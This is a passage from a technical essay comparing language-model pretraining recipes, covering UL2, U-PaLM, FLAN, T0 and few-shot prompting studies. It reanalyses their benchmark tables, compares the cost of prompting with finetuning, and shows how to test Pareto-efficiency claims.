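|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, finetuned | 62.24 | 72.00 | 72.50 | 65.50 | 73.10 |
| XSum, finetuned | 28.18 | 31.05 | 31.69 | 28.90 | 31.86 |
| Schema-Guided Dialog, finetuned | 55.44 | 55.80 | 55.70 | 55.80 | 56.10 |
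| ToTTo, finetuned | 59.40 | 61.25 | 60.94 | 60.39 | 61.50 |
| SuperGLUE, one-shot | 39.22 | 38.51 | 39.74 | 42.30 | 41.30 |
| XSum, one-shot | 1.16 | 7.49 | 5.13 | 8.01 | 11.51 |
| Schema-Guided Dialog, one-shot | 1.40 | 1.43 | 8.70 | 6.30 | 6.63 |
| ToTTo, one-shot | 0.20 | 2.10 | 7.30 | 5.80 | 6.50 |
| Negative log perplexity (closer to zero is better) | −2.35 | −7.23 | −2.40 | −2.34 | −2.55 |

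The UL2 encoder-decoder beat the T5-like baseline on all nine measures, with an overall gain of 43.6%. It beat the GPT-like baseline, a causal decoder, on eight of the nine, with an overall gain of 76.1%, but the baseline was better at predicting ordinary text. The UL2 decoder beat the GPT-like baseline on all nine measures, with an overall gain of 45.7%.

The overall percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. After finetuning, the UL2 encoder-decoder beat the T5-like baseline by between 0.4% and 2.6%. The large gains come from prompted tasks on which the baselines scored almost nothing. For example, a rise from 1.43 to 6.63 on one-shot Schema-Guided Dialog counts as a 363% gain, though finetuned models score about 56 on the same data. All the one-shot SuperGLUE scores are also below 47.1, the score for always guessing the most frequent answer. A plain average of the nine gains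 over the GPT-like baseline would be about 590%. Tay and colleagues normalised the overall figure to give every task equal weight, which reduces the effect of these huge percentages, but they don't give the formula.

The equal mix of two older objectives gets much of the benefit. It scored higher than the UL2 encoder-decoder on three measures and was within a point of it on all four finetuned tasks. This supports the idea that mixing helps, but suggests that UL2's particular seven settings account for less of the benefit.

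Among the decoders, the mixture did not produce the best finetuned SuperGLUE score. A decoder trained only on span corruption scored 67.67, about two points more than the UL2 decoder, but it scored only 1.16 on one-shot XSum.

### Changing the proportions of the mixture

Tay and colleagues also trained encoder-decoders on twelve versions of the mixture, labelled A to L, and tested them on SuperGLUE and XSum. Five of these versions, all with corruption rates of 15% and 50%, show the trade-off within one family of models.

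| Variant | Mean span lengths | Share of S-denoising | SuperGLUE, finetuned | XSum, finetuned | SuperGLUE, one-shot | XSum, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3, 8, 12 | 0% | 73.7 | 32.0 | 39.3 | 2.6 |
| C | 3, 8, 12 | 14% | 71.9 | 32.1 | 38.6 | 4.1 |
| L | 3, 8, 64 | 0% | 70.1 | 32.1 | 38.0 | 7.3 |
| F | 3, 8, 64 | 17% | 70.6 | 31.6 | 41.3 | 11.5 |
| J | 3, 8, 64 | 50% | 71.3 | 31.6 | 38.1 | 11.8 |

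Variant K, which has no S-denoising, got the highest finetuned SuperGLUE score of the twelve variants, 73.7, but only 2.6 on one-shot XSum. Variant J, with half its training on S-denoising, scored 71.3 on SuperGLUE and 11.8 on XSum. A developer who chose J over K would lose 2.4 points on finetuned SuperGLUE and get more than four times the score on one-shot XSum.

K and J differ in both S-denoising and span length, but most of the trade-off between them seems to come from span length. K and L both lack S-denoising, and L, which differs only in its longer spans, scored 3.6 points lower on finetuned SuperGLUE and 4.7 points higher on one-shot XSum. Adding S-denoising to the longer spans raised both scores. Adding it to the short spans raised XSum by 1.5 points and lowered SuperGLUE by 1.8.

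Tay and colleagues recommend only about 20% S-denoising. Their evidence is mainly one-shot SuperGLUE scores, which fell from 41.3 to 38.1 between variants F and J, and from 42.7 to 38.1 in another pair of variants with spans of up to 32 tokens. Their other conclusions fit the results less well. They describe a variant with spans of 8 and 64 tokens and no 50% corruption as performing poorly, yet it scored 72.5 on finetuned SuperGLUE and 10.9 on one-shot XSum, one of the better combinations among the twelve variants.

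Variant F raises a bigger problem. It has the same span lengths, corruption rates and one-shot scores as UL2's final mixture, but its finetuned SuperGLUE score is 70.6, compared with the headline 73.1. Tay and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 70.6 is the right figure for the final mixture, UL2 scores below the T5-like baseline on this measure and leads in eight of the nine comparisons instead of all nine.

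### Results at 1 billion and 20 billion parameters

To check the effect of scale, Tay and colleagues trained a UL2 encoder-decoder of about 1 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and compared it with a T5 of the same size and a GPT-like decoder half the size. The XSum, Schema-Guided Dialog and ToTTo scores are ROUGE-L.

| Measure | GPT-like | T5 | UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, finetuned | 62.3 | 84.7 | 83.3 |
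| XSum, finetuned | 30.2 | 35.6 | 35.9 |
| Schema-Guided Dialog, finetuned | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| ToTTo, finetuned | 60.3 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| SuperGLUE, one-shot | 36.4 | 29.4 | 45.4 |
| XSum, one-shot | 1.1 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| Schema-Guided Dialog, one-shot | 3.5 | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| ToTTo, one-shot | 0.0 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

UL2 beat T5 on seven of the eight measures, including all the prompted ones, but scored 1.4 points lower on finetuned SuperGLUE. That gap is probably too large to be noise, since repeated runs of the T5 baseline varied by only about 0.4 points. The 1B run therefore contradicts the literal claim that one recipe leads in every regime. It fits the weaker claim that a mixed recipe can come close to the leader after finetuning and be well ahead when prompted.

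The GPT-like baseline looks suspiciously weak. Its finetuned SuperGLUE score of 62.3 is almost the same as that of the much smaller model in the first comparison, which trained on a fifteenth of the text. T5, by contrast, went from 72.0 to 84.7. Something in the setup may have lowered the causal decoder's score.

The team then trained UL2, an encoder-decoder with 20 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, which took slightly more than a month. On one-shot XSum it scored 19.8 ROUGE-L, against 10.7 for an 11-billion-parameter T5 with extra prefix-language-modelling training. The more relevant comparison is with PaLM, Google's family of causal decoders, whose 8-billion-parameter version needs about as much compute as UL2. That version scored 7.9 on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, against 8.6 for UL2. *UL2 20B*, Google's announcement of the model (Tay and Dehghani, 2022), gives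 4.5 for the same PaLM model, which makes UL2's lead look much bigger. The largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 12.2.

Tay and colleagues also report state-of-the-art results on about 50 finetuned tasks. They paused pretraining every 50,000 to 100,000 steps, finetuned the model on each remaining task, and dropped a task once they had matched the record. No single version of the weights achieved all the results, which makes them weaker evidence for one universal model, though the team says the three versions it released were consistently good.

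### Mode tokens and why Flan-UL2 dropped them

Tay and colleagues tested the mode tokens on a UL2 encoder-decoder pretrained on only 7 billion tokens, with one example in the prompt.

| Model and token | XSum, ROUGE-1 | XSum, ROUGE-L | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 baseline | 6.9 | 6.1 | 33.9 |
| UL2, no token | 13.2 | 10.8 | 38.3 |
| UL2, R token | 13.5 | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| UL2, S token | 11.6 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
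| UL2, X token | 8.9 | 7.6 | 38.7 |

They report a 48% gap between the right and the wrong token on XSum, which matches the difference in ROUGE-1 between no token (13.2) and the X token (8.9). The best token, R, scored only 2% higher than no token, so in this test adding a token could lower the score much more than raise it. On SuperGLUE, the choice of token made little difference.

The right token is also hard to guess. In the released 20B model, the R token is labelled NLU (language understanding), X is labelled NLG (language generation), and S is labelled S2S (turning one sequence into another). Summarising an article is a generation task, yet the X token gave the worst summaries in the small test. On zero-shot SuperGLUE, a suite of eight understanding tasks, S2S was the best token for six tasks and NLU for the other two. Finding the best token requires trying all three on labelled examples,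 which a real zero-shot user doesn't have.

Flan-UL2 is the 20B model after instruction tuning on Flan, Google's collection of tasks written as prompts. The release post, *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, describes the mode tokens as more or less mandatory for good performance but cumbersome, because they often require changes when people finetune or run the model. The Flan data also lacked them. Tay and colleagues admit that adding them to every Flan task would have been the better solution, but it seemed like too much work. Instead they trained the model for 100,000 more steps without the mode tokens, until it no longer needed them, and then applied the instruction tuning. They also raised the input limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens, since 512 leaves little room for examples in a prompt.

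Part of the original idea of UL2 was to let users choose a mode for each task. Dropping the mode tokens removed that choice, so the version meant for general use behaves like any other instruction-tuned model.

Flan-UL2's advantage over an instruction-tuned T5 was small. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 55.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects, and 45.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Flan-UL2, with nearly twice as many parameters, scored 55.7 and 45.9. Its lead was larger when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (52.2 against 48.6 on MMLU), but both models still scored lower than when asked for the answer directly. Flan-UL2's average over the four tests, 49.1 in the release post, is about three points below that of an instruction-tuned PaLM with 62 billion parameters. The post gives the PaLM average as 49.9, but the model's four scores average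 52.2.

### U-PaLM

In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) tried applying a mixed recipe with less compute. They took PaLM, which Google had already pretrained with causal language modelling, briefly continued its training on a UL2 mixture, and called the result U-PaLM.

The extra training of the 540-billion-parameter model ran for 20,000 steps, each with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens. This was about 1.3 billion tokens in total, added 0.16% to the compute used for the original training, and took five days on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The text came from PaLM's own training data, so it contained no new facts. The team removed the causal mask over the input, as in a prefix language model, and replaced UL2's seven settings with three: 50% prefix language modelling, 25% regular span corruption and 25% extreme span corruption.

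They measured prompted performance as an average over 26 tasks, 21 zero-shot and five one-shot, and applied the same treatment to three checkpoints (saved versions) of PaLM.

| PaLM's training before the switch | PaLM | U-PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| 182 billion tokens | 62.7 | 64.1 |
| 329 billion tokens | 63.8 | 66.2 |
| 780 billion tokens (complete) | 66.5 | 69.4 |

U-PaLM from the middle checkpoint almost matched the complete PaLM, so the extra steps improved performance about as much as doubling the causal training. At the last checkpoint, U-PaLM did better on 21 of the 26 tasks. On one of them, CB, the score rose from 51.8 to 69.6. CB has only 56 validation examples, and PaLM's score on it had moved up and down between checkpoints, but the average still rises by about 2.3 points without it.

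Finetuned performance improved too. On SuperGLUE, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 83.4 to 86.1 and the 62-billion-parameter model from 89.5 to 91.4. The team didn't finetune the largest model because of the cost. The same short stage of training improved both prompted and finetuned performance, which supports the mixed view better than the results from the small UL2 models do, because the models here do the prompted tasks well enough for a meaningful comparison.

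However, Tay, Wei and colleagues changed the attention mask and the objective together and report no run that changed only one, so their experiment doesn't separate the two effects. They found that U-PaLM did especially well on tasks such as working out whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the start, and they suggest that reading the prompt in both directions helps. If so, some of the benefit comes from the mask.

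Their result also seems to conflict with the BigScience finding that conversion takes at least 30% as much training as the original run, but the BigScience group trained until the converted model's loss matched that of a model trained from scratch on the new objective. The U-PaLM team only checked whether benchmark scores went up, which took far less training.

U-PaLM's recipe also differs from UL2's. More than 99% of U-PaLM's training was causal language modelling, which UL2 left out entirely. Tay, Wei and colleagues write that the mixture would need much more causal modelling if a model were trained on it from the start. They also suggest that a model may do best by learning basic language modelling first and infilling afterwards. Similarly, the encoders that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained did best with causal modelling first and masked modelling for the rest of training.

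### Other teams' attempts

Two teams outside Google had trouble with UL2's mixture when they trained on it from the start.

In *CodeGen2*, Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues at Salesforce (2023) trained 1-billion-parameter models to write code. The model trained with the UL2 objective and its mode tokens solved 9 percentage points fewer problems than a causal baseline on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write a program from a short description. That is a large loss, since the 1-billion-parameter model they released solves only 10.3% of the problems. They suspected the S-denoiser was the cause, because it supplies 75% of the text on average and the model writes only the rest, so it gets little practice at writing long stretches of ordinary text. They settled on a mixture of causal language modelling and span corruption, which matched the baseline's zero-shot performance.

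They also compared the prefix mask with the causal one. The prefix mask generally helped on finetuned SuperGLUE tasks, but a much smaller encoder still did better. On few-shot XSum, where UL2 had improved so much, they saw no meaningful difference between the two masks.

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter decoder on a UL2 mixture with 50% prefix language modelling. The model learned faster at first, then almost stopped improving, and after 780 billion tokens they switched to causal language modelling. They think span corruption became too easy. They also reduced the share of code in the training data when they switched, so the effect of the switch alone is unclear. For a larger model, they used the mixture only for the first 50 billion tokens, as an easy start. U-PaLM used the reverse order, and nobody has tested the two orders against each other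 at this scale.

The evidence from very small models is more favourable. Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, trained a single network of 119 million parameters on both causal and masked language modelling, using only 100 million words of text. The network predicts the next token at each position in both modes, so the same weights work for either and only the input and the attention mask change. Mixed training beat either objective alone, but the best ratio depended on how they used the model. At least seven parts masked to one part causal worked best when the model could read in both directions, while more balanced ratios were better with a causal mask. Their mixed model is a better compromise than a specialised one, but the developer still has to decide which use to favour when setting the ratio.

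*Birdie* (2024) describes a later variant of UL2 for decoder-only models that restores ordinary next-token prediction and has fewer kinds of infilling. According to *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), Google also used UL2-like objectives at large scale to train PaLM 2. In *What happened to BERT & T5?*, Tay writes that general-purpose models quite often combine causal language modelling with some denoising, but that developers can do without the denoising.

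## The view that scale and later training make the recipe matter less

On a third view, developers worry too much about the pretraining recipe. A large enough model can do most tasks from a prompt whatever its recipe, and instruction tuning supplies much of what pretraining left out. People who hold this view also tend to give prompted scores more weight than finetuned ones, since a prompted model can attempt a task that nobody has collected labels for.

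### The GPT-3 argument

In 2020, Brown and colleagues argued for prompting because finetuned systems needed thousands or tens of thousands of labelled examples for each new task, while a person can usually manage with a short instruction or a few examples. They thought a large enough language model could learn to do the same, and tested this by training plain causal decoders in eight sizes. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) reprints few-shot scores for five of these models on SuperGLUE's development data.

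| Parameters | BoolQ | COPA | WiC | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 43.1 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| 350 million | 60.6 | 64.0 | 55.0 | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 62.0 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 64.1 | 77.0 | 53.0 | 60.0 |
| 175 billion | 77.5 | 92.0 | 55.3 | 73.2 |

The largest model has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 23 points higher on average, or about seven points for every tenfold increase in parameters. On BoolQ, the smallest model does worse than always answering "yes" would. Scores on WiC hardly change with model size.

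On the test data, the largest model's average of 71.8 was just above finetuned BERT's 69.0 but 17 points below the best finetuned system's 89.0. Brown and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the recipe. They list the lack of bidirectional reading and denoising among GPT-3's limitations and suspect that this hurts performance on tasks that compare two pieces of text, such as WiC. They also expect that a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size would do better after finetuning. They argued that prompting would keep improving with scale, which is compatible with the recipe view.

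### Instruction tuning in FLAN and T0

GPT-3 performed much worse when given only an instruction than when also given examples. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suggested that an instruction alone looks too little like the text a model sees in pretraining, and that a model could learn to follow instructions by training on other tasks. They finetuned LaMDA-PT, Google's 137-billion-parameter causal decoder, on 62 datasets rewritten as instructions, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" They called the result FLAN.

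To test models on tasks that were new to them, Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into twelve types, such as translation and sentiment analysis. For each type they wanted to test, they trained a separate model without any datasets of that type. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers in the prompt, because a model may otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", which makes "yes" itself look less likely than it should.

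Zero-shot FLAN, using the prompt wording that did best on development data, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. This comparison mixes the effect of instruction tuning with that of a different base model, so comparing FLAN with its own base model, LaMDA-PT, is more informative. On BoolQ, for example, FLAN averaged 80.2 zero-shot, above GPT-3's few-shot 77.5, but LaMDA-PT scored 81.0 without instruction tuning.

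| Task and metric | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot | System trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment), accuracy | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 97.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions), exact match | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 57.2 | 51.0 |
| English to French, BLEU (shared word sequences) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 33.9 | 35.0 |
| WebNLG (data to text), ROUGE-L | 11.8 | 56.5 | 43.4 | 58.8 | 71.0 |

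On the first three tasks, instruction tuning helped about as much as putting examples in the base model's prompt, and adding examples to FLAN's prompt gained only one to two more points. This suggests that the examples mostly showed the base model which task to do, which FLAN could work out from the instruction. On WebNLG, examples still added 15 points, possibly because they show what the output should look like, but FLAN remained well behind the specialised system.

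The training used much less compute than pretraining. It ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, and took around 60 hours on 128 TPU cores. The wording of the tasks mattered a lot. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same data without instructions, the average over four held-out types of task fell from 55.2 to 37.3.

Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already look like text to be continued, and FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. It made the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, better at unseen tasks, but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity.

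T0's results cast doubt on that explanation. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) instruction-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on a similar mixture and tested it on four held-out types of task. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at a sixteenth of the size, and a 3-billion-parameter version also improved. If anything, the comparison put T0 at a disadvantage, because its score was the median over many prompts, while GPT-3's came from a single prompt. When the team tested GPT-3 on RTE with ten prompts, its median accuracy was 53.0%, close to chance, while Brown and colleagues had reported 63.5%.

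Sanh and colleagues give two reasons why instruction tuning helped their small models but not FLAN's. T5 was pretrained with a different recipe, and their own prompts were more varied. If the first reason is right, the recipe determines how large a model must be before instruction tuning helps. But the causal decoder in the later BigScience comparison gained 9 points on T0-Eval from T0's training data with only 4.8 billion parameters. FLAN's trouble at 8 billion parameters therefore probably had more to do with its prompts or training settings than with its causal recipe.

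### Training on zero-shot and few-shot prompts together

T0's training prompts contained only instructions, and other teams trained only on few-shot prompts, which include examples. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, expected a model tuned on both kinds to lose some performance on each, especially if it was small. They instruction-tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on 1,836 tasks with both kinds of prompt, and again without the few-shot prompts.

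| Test | Zero-shot, mixed training | Zero-shot, no few-shot prompts | Few-shot, mixed training | Few-shot, no few-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks included in the training | 73.8 | 72.5 | 74.8 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | 50.3 | 47.3 | 52.4 | 38.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 26.2 | 27.6 | 39.3 | 30.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, step by step | 33.9 | 18.6 | 35.2 | 23.3 |
| Other step-by-step tasks | 35.8 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 28.6 |

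Mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts raised every few-shot score, by 5.5 to 13.7 points, and three of the five zero-shot scores, including MMLU by 3.0 points. The other two zero-shot scores fell by 1.4 and 3.1 points, so Longpre and colleagues slightly overstate the gain when they describe it as holding in all settings. When they varied the proportions, as little as 5% few-shot prompts markedly improved zero-shot performance, and any share between 10% and 90% worked better than training on one kind alone. Within instruction tuning, then, there is mostly no trade-off between zero-shot and few-shot performance.

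Longpre and colleagues tuned the same pretrained T5 on four different collections of tasks, and its zero-shot MMLU score ranged from 35.6 to 50.3. That 14.7-point spread is almost the same as the 14.8-point gap between the best and worst pretraining recipes on T0-Eval in the BigScience study. The tests differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it supports the claim that later training matters about as much as the recipe. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the recipe hardly matters.

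Their results give less support to the idea that size determines performance. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.3 zero-shot and 52.4 few-shot on MMLU, while OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned causal decoder from Meta with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.1 and 47.1. The two models differ in architecture, objective and tuning data, so the comparison can't show which of these made up for the 58-fold difference in size.

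These gains are also limited in scope. Tay warns in *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2* that the Flan tasks are mostly academic, with short answers, but adds that Flan tuning still improves open-ended writing.

### How causal decoders became the default

Tay, who had worked on denoising models, argues in the 2024 essay *What happened to BERT & T5?* that BERT-style models fell out of use because, between about 2018 and 2021, people stopped wanting one finetuned model per task and started wanting one model for everything. BERT-style models need a classification head for each task, which makes them a poor fit for that goal. T5 and GPT can both write any answer as text, and T5 kept the benefits of denoising, so BERT had few remaining advantages.

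That explains the end of BERT but not why developers preferred GPT's design to T5's. Tay regards the two designs as closely related, with different practical drawbacks. An encoder-decoder needs fixed lengths for input and output, so if the input length is 1,024 tokens, a shorter text still takes up 1,024 positions, with padding filling the rest. A prefix language model avoids this padding but makes it harder to cache the vectors of text it has already processed. In a causal decoder those vectors never depend on later text, so the server can reuse them when a user adds a message to a conversation. If every input token can depend on every other, the new message changes all the vectors. Denoising also makes few-shot prompting awkward because it rearranges the text.

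Tay also thinks that bidirectional reading helps a lot in small models but is generally optional in large ones. This claim matters most to the view that scale makes the recipe less important, but Tay calls it mostly anecdotal. The experimental results are mixed. Artetxe and colleagues found the same recipe effects at every size they tried, up to 6.7 billion parameters. U-PaLM's gain on finetuned SuperGLUE shrank from 2.7 points at 8 billion parameters to 1.9 at 62 billion, but gains are also harder to get when scores are already near 90. The recipe's effect is clearer in small models. Tay notes that a much smaller T5 beats the 62-billion-parameter PaLM when both are finetuned on a single task, and suspects that many practitioners still see this in production.

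The Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models that researchers now test are all causal decoders. Even teams that want an encoder-decoder may start from one. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) copied the weights of pretrained decoder-only Gemma models into both an encoder and a decoder, added the layers that connect the two, and continued pretraining. It compared a UL2 objective with prefix language modelling for this last stage, so the older recipes now serve to adapt a causal model instead of replacing it.

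### Whether strong models still need examples

If instruction tuning teaches a model what its users want, examples in the prompt should matter less as models improve. The most detailed test of this is in mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral models on 1,319 school word problems (GSM8K) and 5,000 competition problems (MATH). Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

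Cheng and colleagues found that zero-shot prompts did as well as or better than few-shot prompts in most configurations once the scoring program read the boxed answer. Eight worked solutions had seemed to help on GSM8K because the program originally took the last number in the output as the answer, and a model without examples often boxed its answer and then wrote something else. After the correction, where examples helped on GSM8K, they added about 0.2 points, and several methods of selecting them made little difference. Solutions written by stronger models worked better than the standard ones and beat the zero-shot prompt in a few settings. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, however, still gained substantially from examples.

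Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. They found that replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" barely lowered the scores. One of their results doesn't fit this conclusion well, because the examples changed which problems the model solved, but hardly how many. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but it got only 91 of the same problems wrong both times.

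Studies disagree on whether examples in the prompt help reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *From Harm to Help* (2025) added full reasoning traces to the prompts of three Qwen3 models and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on R1's output). Accuracy fell, even for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose own training data was in the same style as the traces. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) gave some of the same R1 models five worked solutions and found gains. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the few-shot prompt was the best of three prompting methods on five of six datasets.

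Those gains varied widely. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the improvement over a direct prompt was 0.6% on one dataset, while on another the score rose from about 10 to 43.3, partly because the baseline was weak. The paper attributes the improvement to less overthinking, so the worked solutions may have helped by keeping the reasoning short, which long traces would not do. That would reconcile the two studies, but neither tested it.

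Examples also help when the task is unfamiliar. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Gemini 2.0 models, with and without a reasoning mode, improved on algebra problems unlike those in the examples. The gains levelled off at around ten examples, and scores mostly declined past fifty. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in some models classifying software requirements, and got the best results by tuning the number of examples for each model.

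A few examples can also be worse than none. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of classification, Llama 3.3 70B performed much worse with a few examples in the prompt and recovered only partly with more. This fits the idea that large models need examples less than small ones, but *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found a small model that did worse with demonstrations and a large one that did better. Llama 2 7B scored 93.6 without demonstrations and at most 88.7 with them, while Qwen2.5 72B went from 89.1 to as high as 99.7. The choice of demonstrations mattered as much as their presence, with Qwen2.5 32B scoring anywhere from 37.3 to 99.2 depending on the ones used.

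GPT-5, the strongest model in these experiments, gained nothing from examples on a task where it had room to improve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had it predict which of two research ideas would give better results, with either no examples or three. Its accuracy went from 57.7% to 57.9% at low reasoning effort, from 59.6% to 59.0% at medium, and from 61.1% to 60.4% at high. Models with only 8 billion parameters, finetuned on thousands of labelled pairs, did better than GPT-5 did with or without examples. Comparing three examples with thousands is not a fair test of prompting against finetuning, but a developer who had the labels would still choose finetuning here.

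### What a long prompt costs

Even if examples in the prompt work, a developer pays for them on every call, while finetuning is paid for once. BoolQ gives a simple way to compare the two. With about 120 tokens per example, ten examples add 1,200 tokens to each call. A finetuning run of ten passes over the 9,427 training examples processes 9,427 × 120 × 10, or about 11.3 million tokens. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as much compute as reading one, so the run costs as much as reading 34 million tokens. Dividing by 1,200 gives the number of calls after which finetuning is cheaper, about 28,000. The length of the examples cancels out, so for a model of the same size

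break-even calls = 3 × training examples × passes / examples in the prompt

With 32 examples in the prompt, the break-even point falls to about 8,800 calls. A service that answers one question per second would reach 28,000 calls in under eight hours.

Defenders of prompting can reply that, if Cheng and colleagues are right, a strong model often needs no examples, so there is no extra cost to recover. When examples do help, a developer can put the same ones at the front of every prompt, so the server can compute their vectors once and reuse them. If a reused token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the break-even point in the BoolQ example rises to about 280,000 calls. A developer loses that saving by drawing new examples for each question, as Brown and colleagues did, or by searching for the most similar ones each time.

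Besides compute, finetuning on BoolQ needs 9,427 labels instead of ten, and the developer has to repeat the run for each new task and whenever a better base model comes out. FLAN's instruction tuning processed about as many tokens as 22 of these BoolQ runs, and the resulting model improved on tasks it had never trained on.

These replies assume that the prompted and finetuned models are the same size, but finetuning often lets a developer use a much smaller one. Suppose the smaller model has a tenth of the parameters and needs a tenth of the compute per token. Reading a BoolQ question then takes as much compute as 12 tokens on the large model instead of 120, and the training run takes as much as 3.4 million. After about 31,000 calls, the small model has used less compute in total, including training, even if the large model uses no examples. For a narrow task with heavy traffic, finetuning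 can therefore still use less compute, provided the small model is accurate enough.

Developers can also combine the two. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a 137-billion-parameter model is expensive to serve, and suggest using FLAN to generate labelled data for training smaller classifiers, which would then handle users' requests.

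## How to test a claim of Pareto efficiency

Tay and colleagues describe UL2 as Pareto-efficient across finetuning and zero-shot use. Testing such a claim means checking every pair of models in a table of scores for dominance and seeing which models remain on the frontier. These checks are objective, but choosing the models, the measures and the methods used to produce each score involves judgment. UL2 is a good practice case because its paper prints most of the raw numbers.

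### UL2's small models on two axes

In their announcement of UL2, Tay and Dehghani plot finetuned SuperGLUE scores against one-shot performance on the three GEM tasks. The table below rebuilds that comparison from the scores of the small models, each trained on 32 billion tokens. One-shot performance here is the mean ROUGE-L over XSum, Schema-Guided Dialog and ToTTo, so the UL2 encoder-decoder scores (11.51 + 6.63 + 6.50) / 3 = 8.21. UniLM is an older mixture of causal language modelling, prefix language modelling and denoising.

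| Objective | Encoder-decoder, finetuned SuperGLUE | Encoder-decoder, one-shot ROUGE-L | Decoder-only, finetuned SuperGLUE | Decoder-only, one-shot ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal language modelling | – | – | 62.24 | 0.74 |
| Prefix language modelling | 69.30 | 5.84 | 62.44 | 3.73 |
| Span corruption | 72.00 | 3.67 | 67.67 | 1.65 |
| Equal mix of causal and span corruption | 72.50 | 7.04 | 63.36 | 1.47 |
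| UniLM | 71.10 | 5.77 | 64.7 | 4.5 |
| UL2 | 73.10 | 8.21 | 65.50 | 6.70 |

The main results table in the UL2 paper omits the UniLM decoder, but its scores can be calculated from the percentage gains given elsewhere in the paper. The same percentages imply that the causal decoder scored 0.62 on one-shot XSum, not the 1.16 printed in the table. Correcting this lowers the causal decoder's mean from 0.92 to 0.74 and doesn't affect the frontier.

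Among the encoder-decoders, UL2 has the highest score on both axes, so it dominates the other four. Among the decoder-only models, span corruption leads on finetuned SuperGLUE and UL2 leads on the one-shot tasks, so neither dominates the other. UL2 dominates the remaining four. A developer who wants a decoder therefore has to choose between 2.2 more points on SuperGLUE and 5 more points of ROUGE-L.

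Whether a model is Pareto-efficient also depends on which baselines it is compared with. Tay and Dehghani list four baseline objectives for their plot: causal language modelling, prefix language modelling, span corruption and UniLM. The encoder-decoders trained on the last three show a clear trade-off, since none dominates another. The list omits an equal mix of two existing objectives, which dominates all three. That mix was enough to remove the trade-off among these encoder-decoders, and UL2 improved on it by 0.6 points of SuperGLUE and 1.2 points of ROUGE-L.

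### More measures leave more survivors

The one-shot axis is an average of three tasks, and UL2's lead over the equal mix comes entirely from XSum, where UL2 scored 11.51 against 5.13. The equal mix did better on Schema-Guided Dialog (8.70 against 6.63) and on ToTTo (7.30 against 6.50). If each task gets its own axis, UL2 no longer dominates the equal mix or the prefix model, which scored 7.11 on Schema-Guided Dialog.

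The same three encoder-decoders are on the frontier when the comparison uses all nine of the paper's measures. UL2 still dominates span corruption and UniLM. Among the six decoder-only models, UL2 dominates only the causal one. It does not dominate the equal-mix decoder because that model beat it by 0.12 points of ROUGE-L on finetuned XSum.

A model can be on the Pareto frontier by chance. If every score were an independent random number, a model would dominate a given rival with probability 1/4 on two measures and 1/512 on nine. Out of five such models, an average of 2.3 would be on the frontier with two measures and 4.96 with nine. A place on a nine-measure frontier is therefore almost worthless as evidence. UL2's dominance over two rivals on all nine measures is much more informative, although the measures are correlated, which makes dominance more likely than 1/512.

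### Finetuned against zero-shot SuperGLUE

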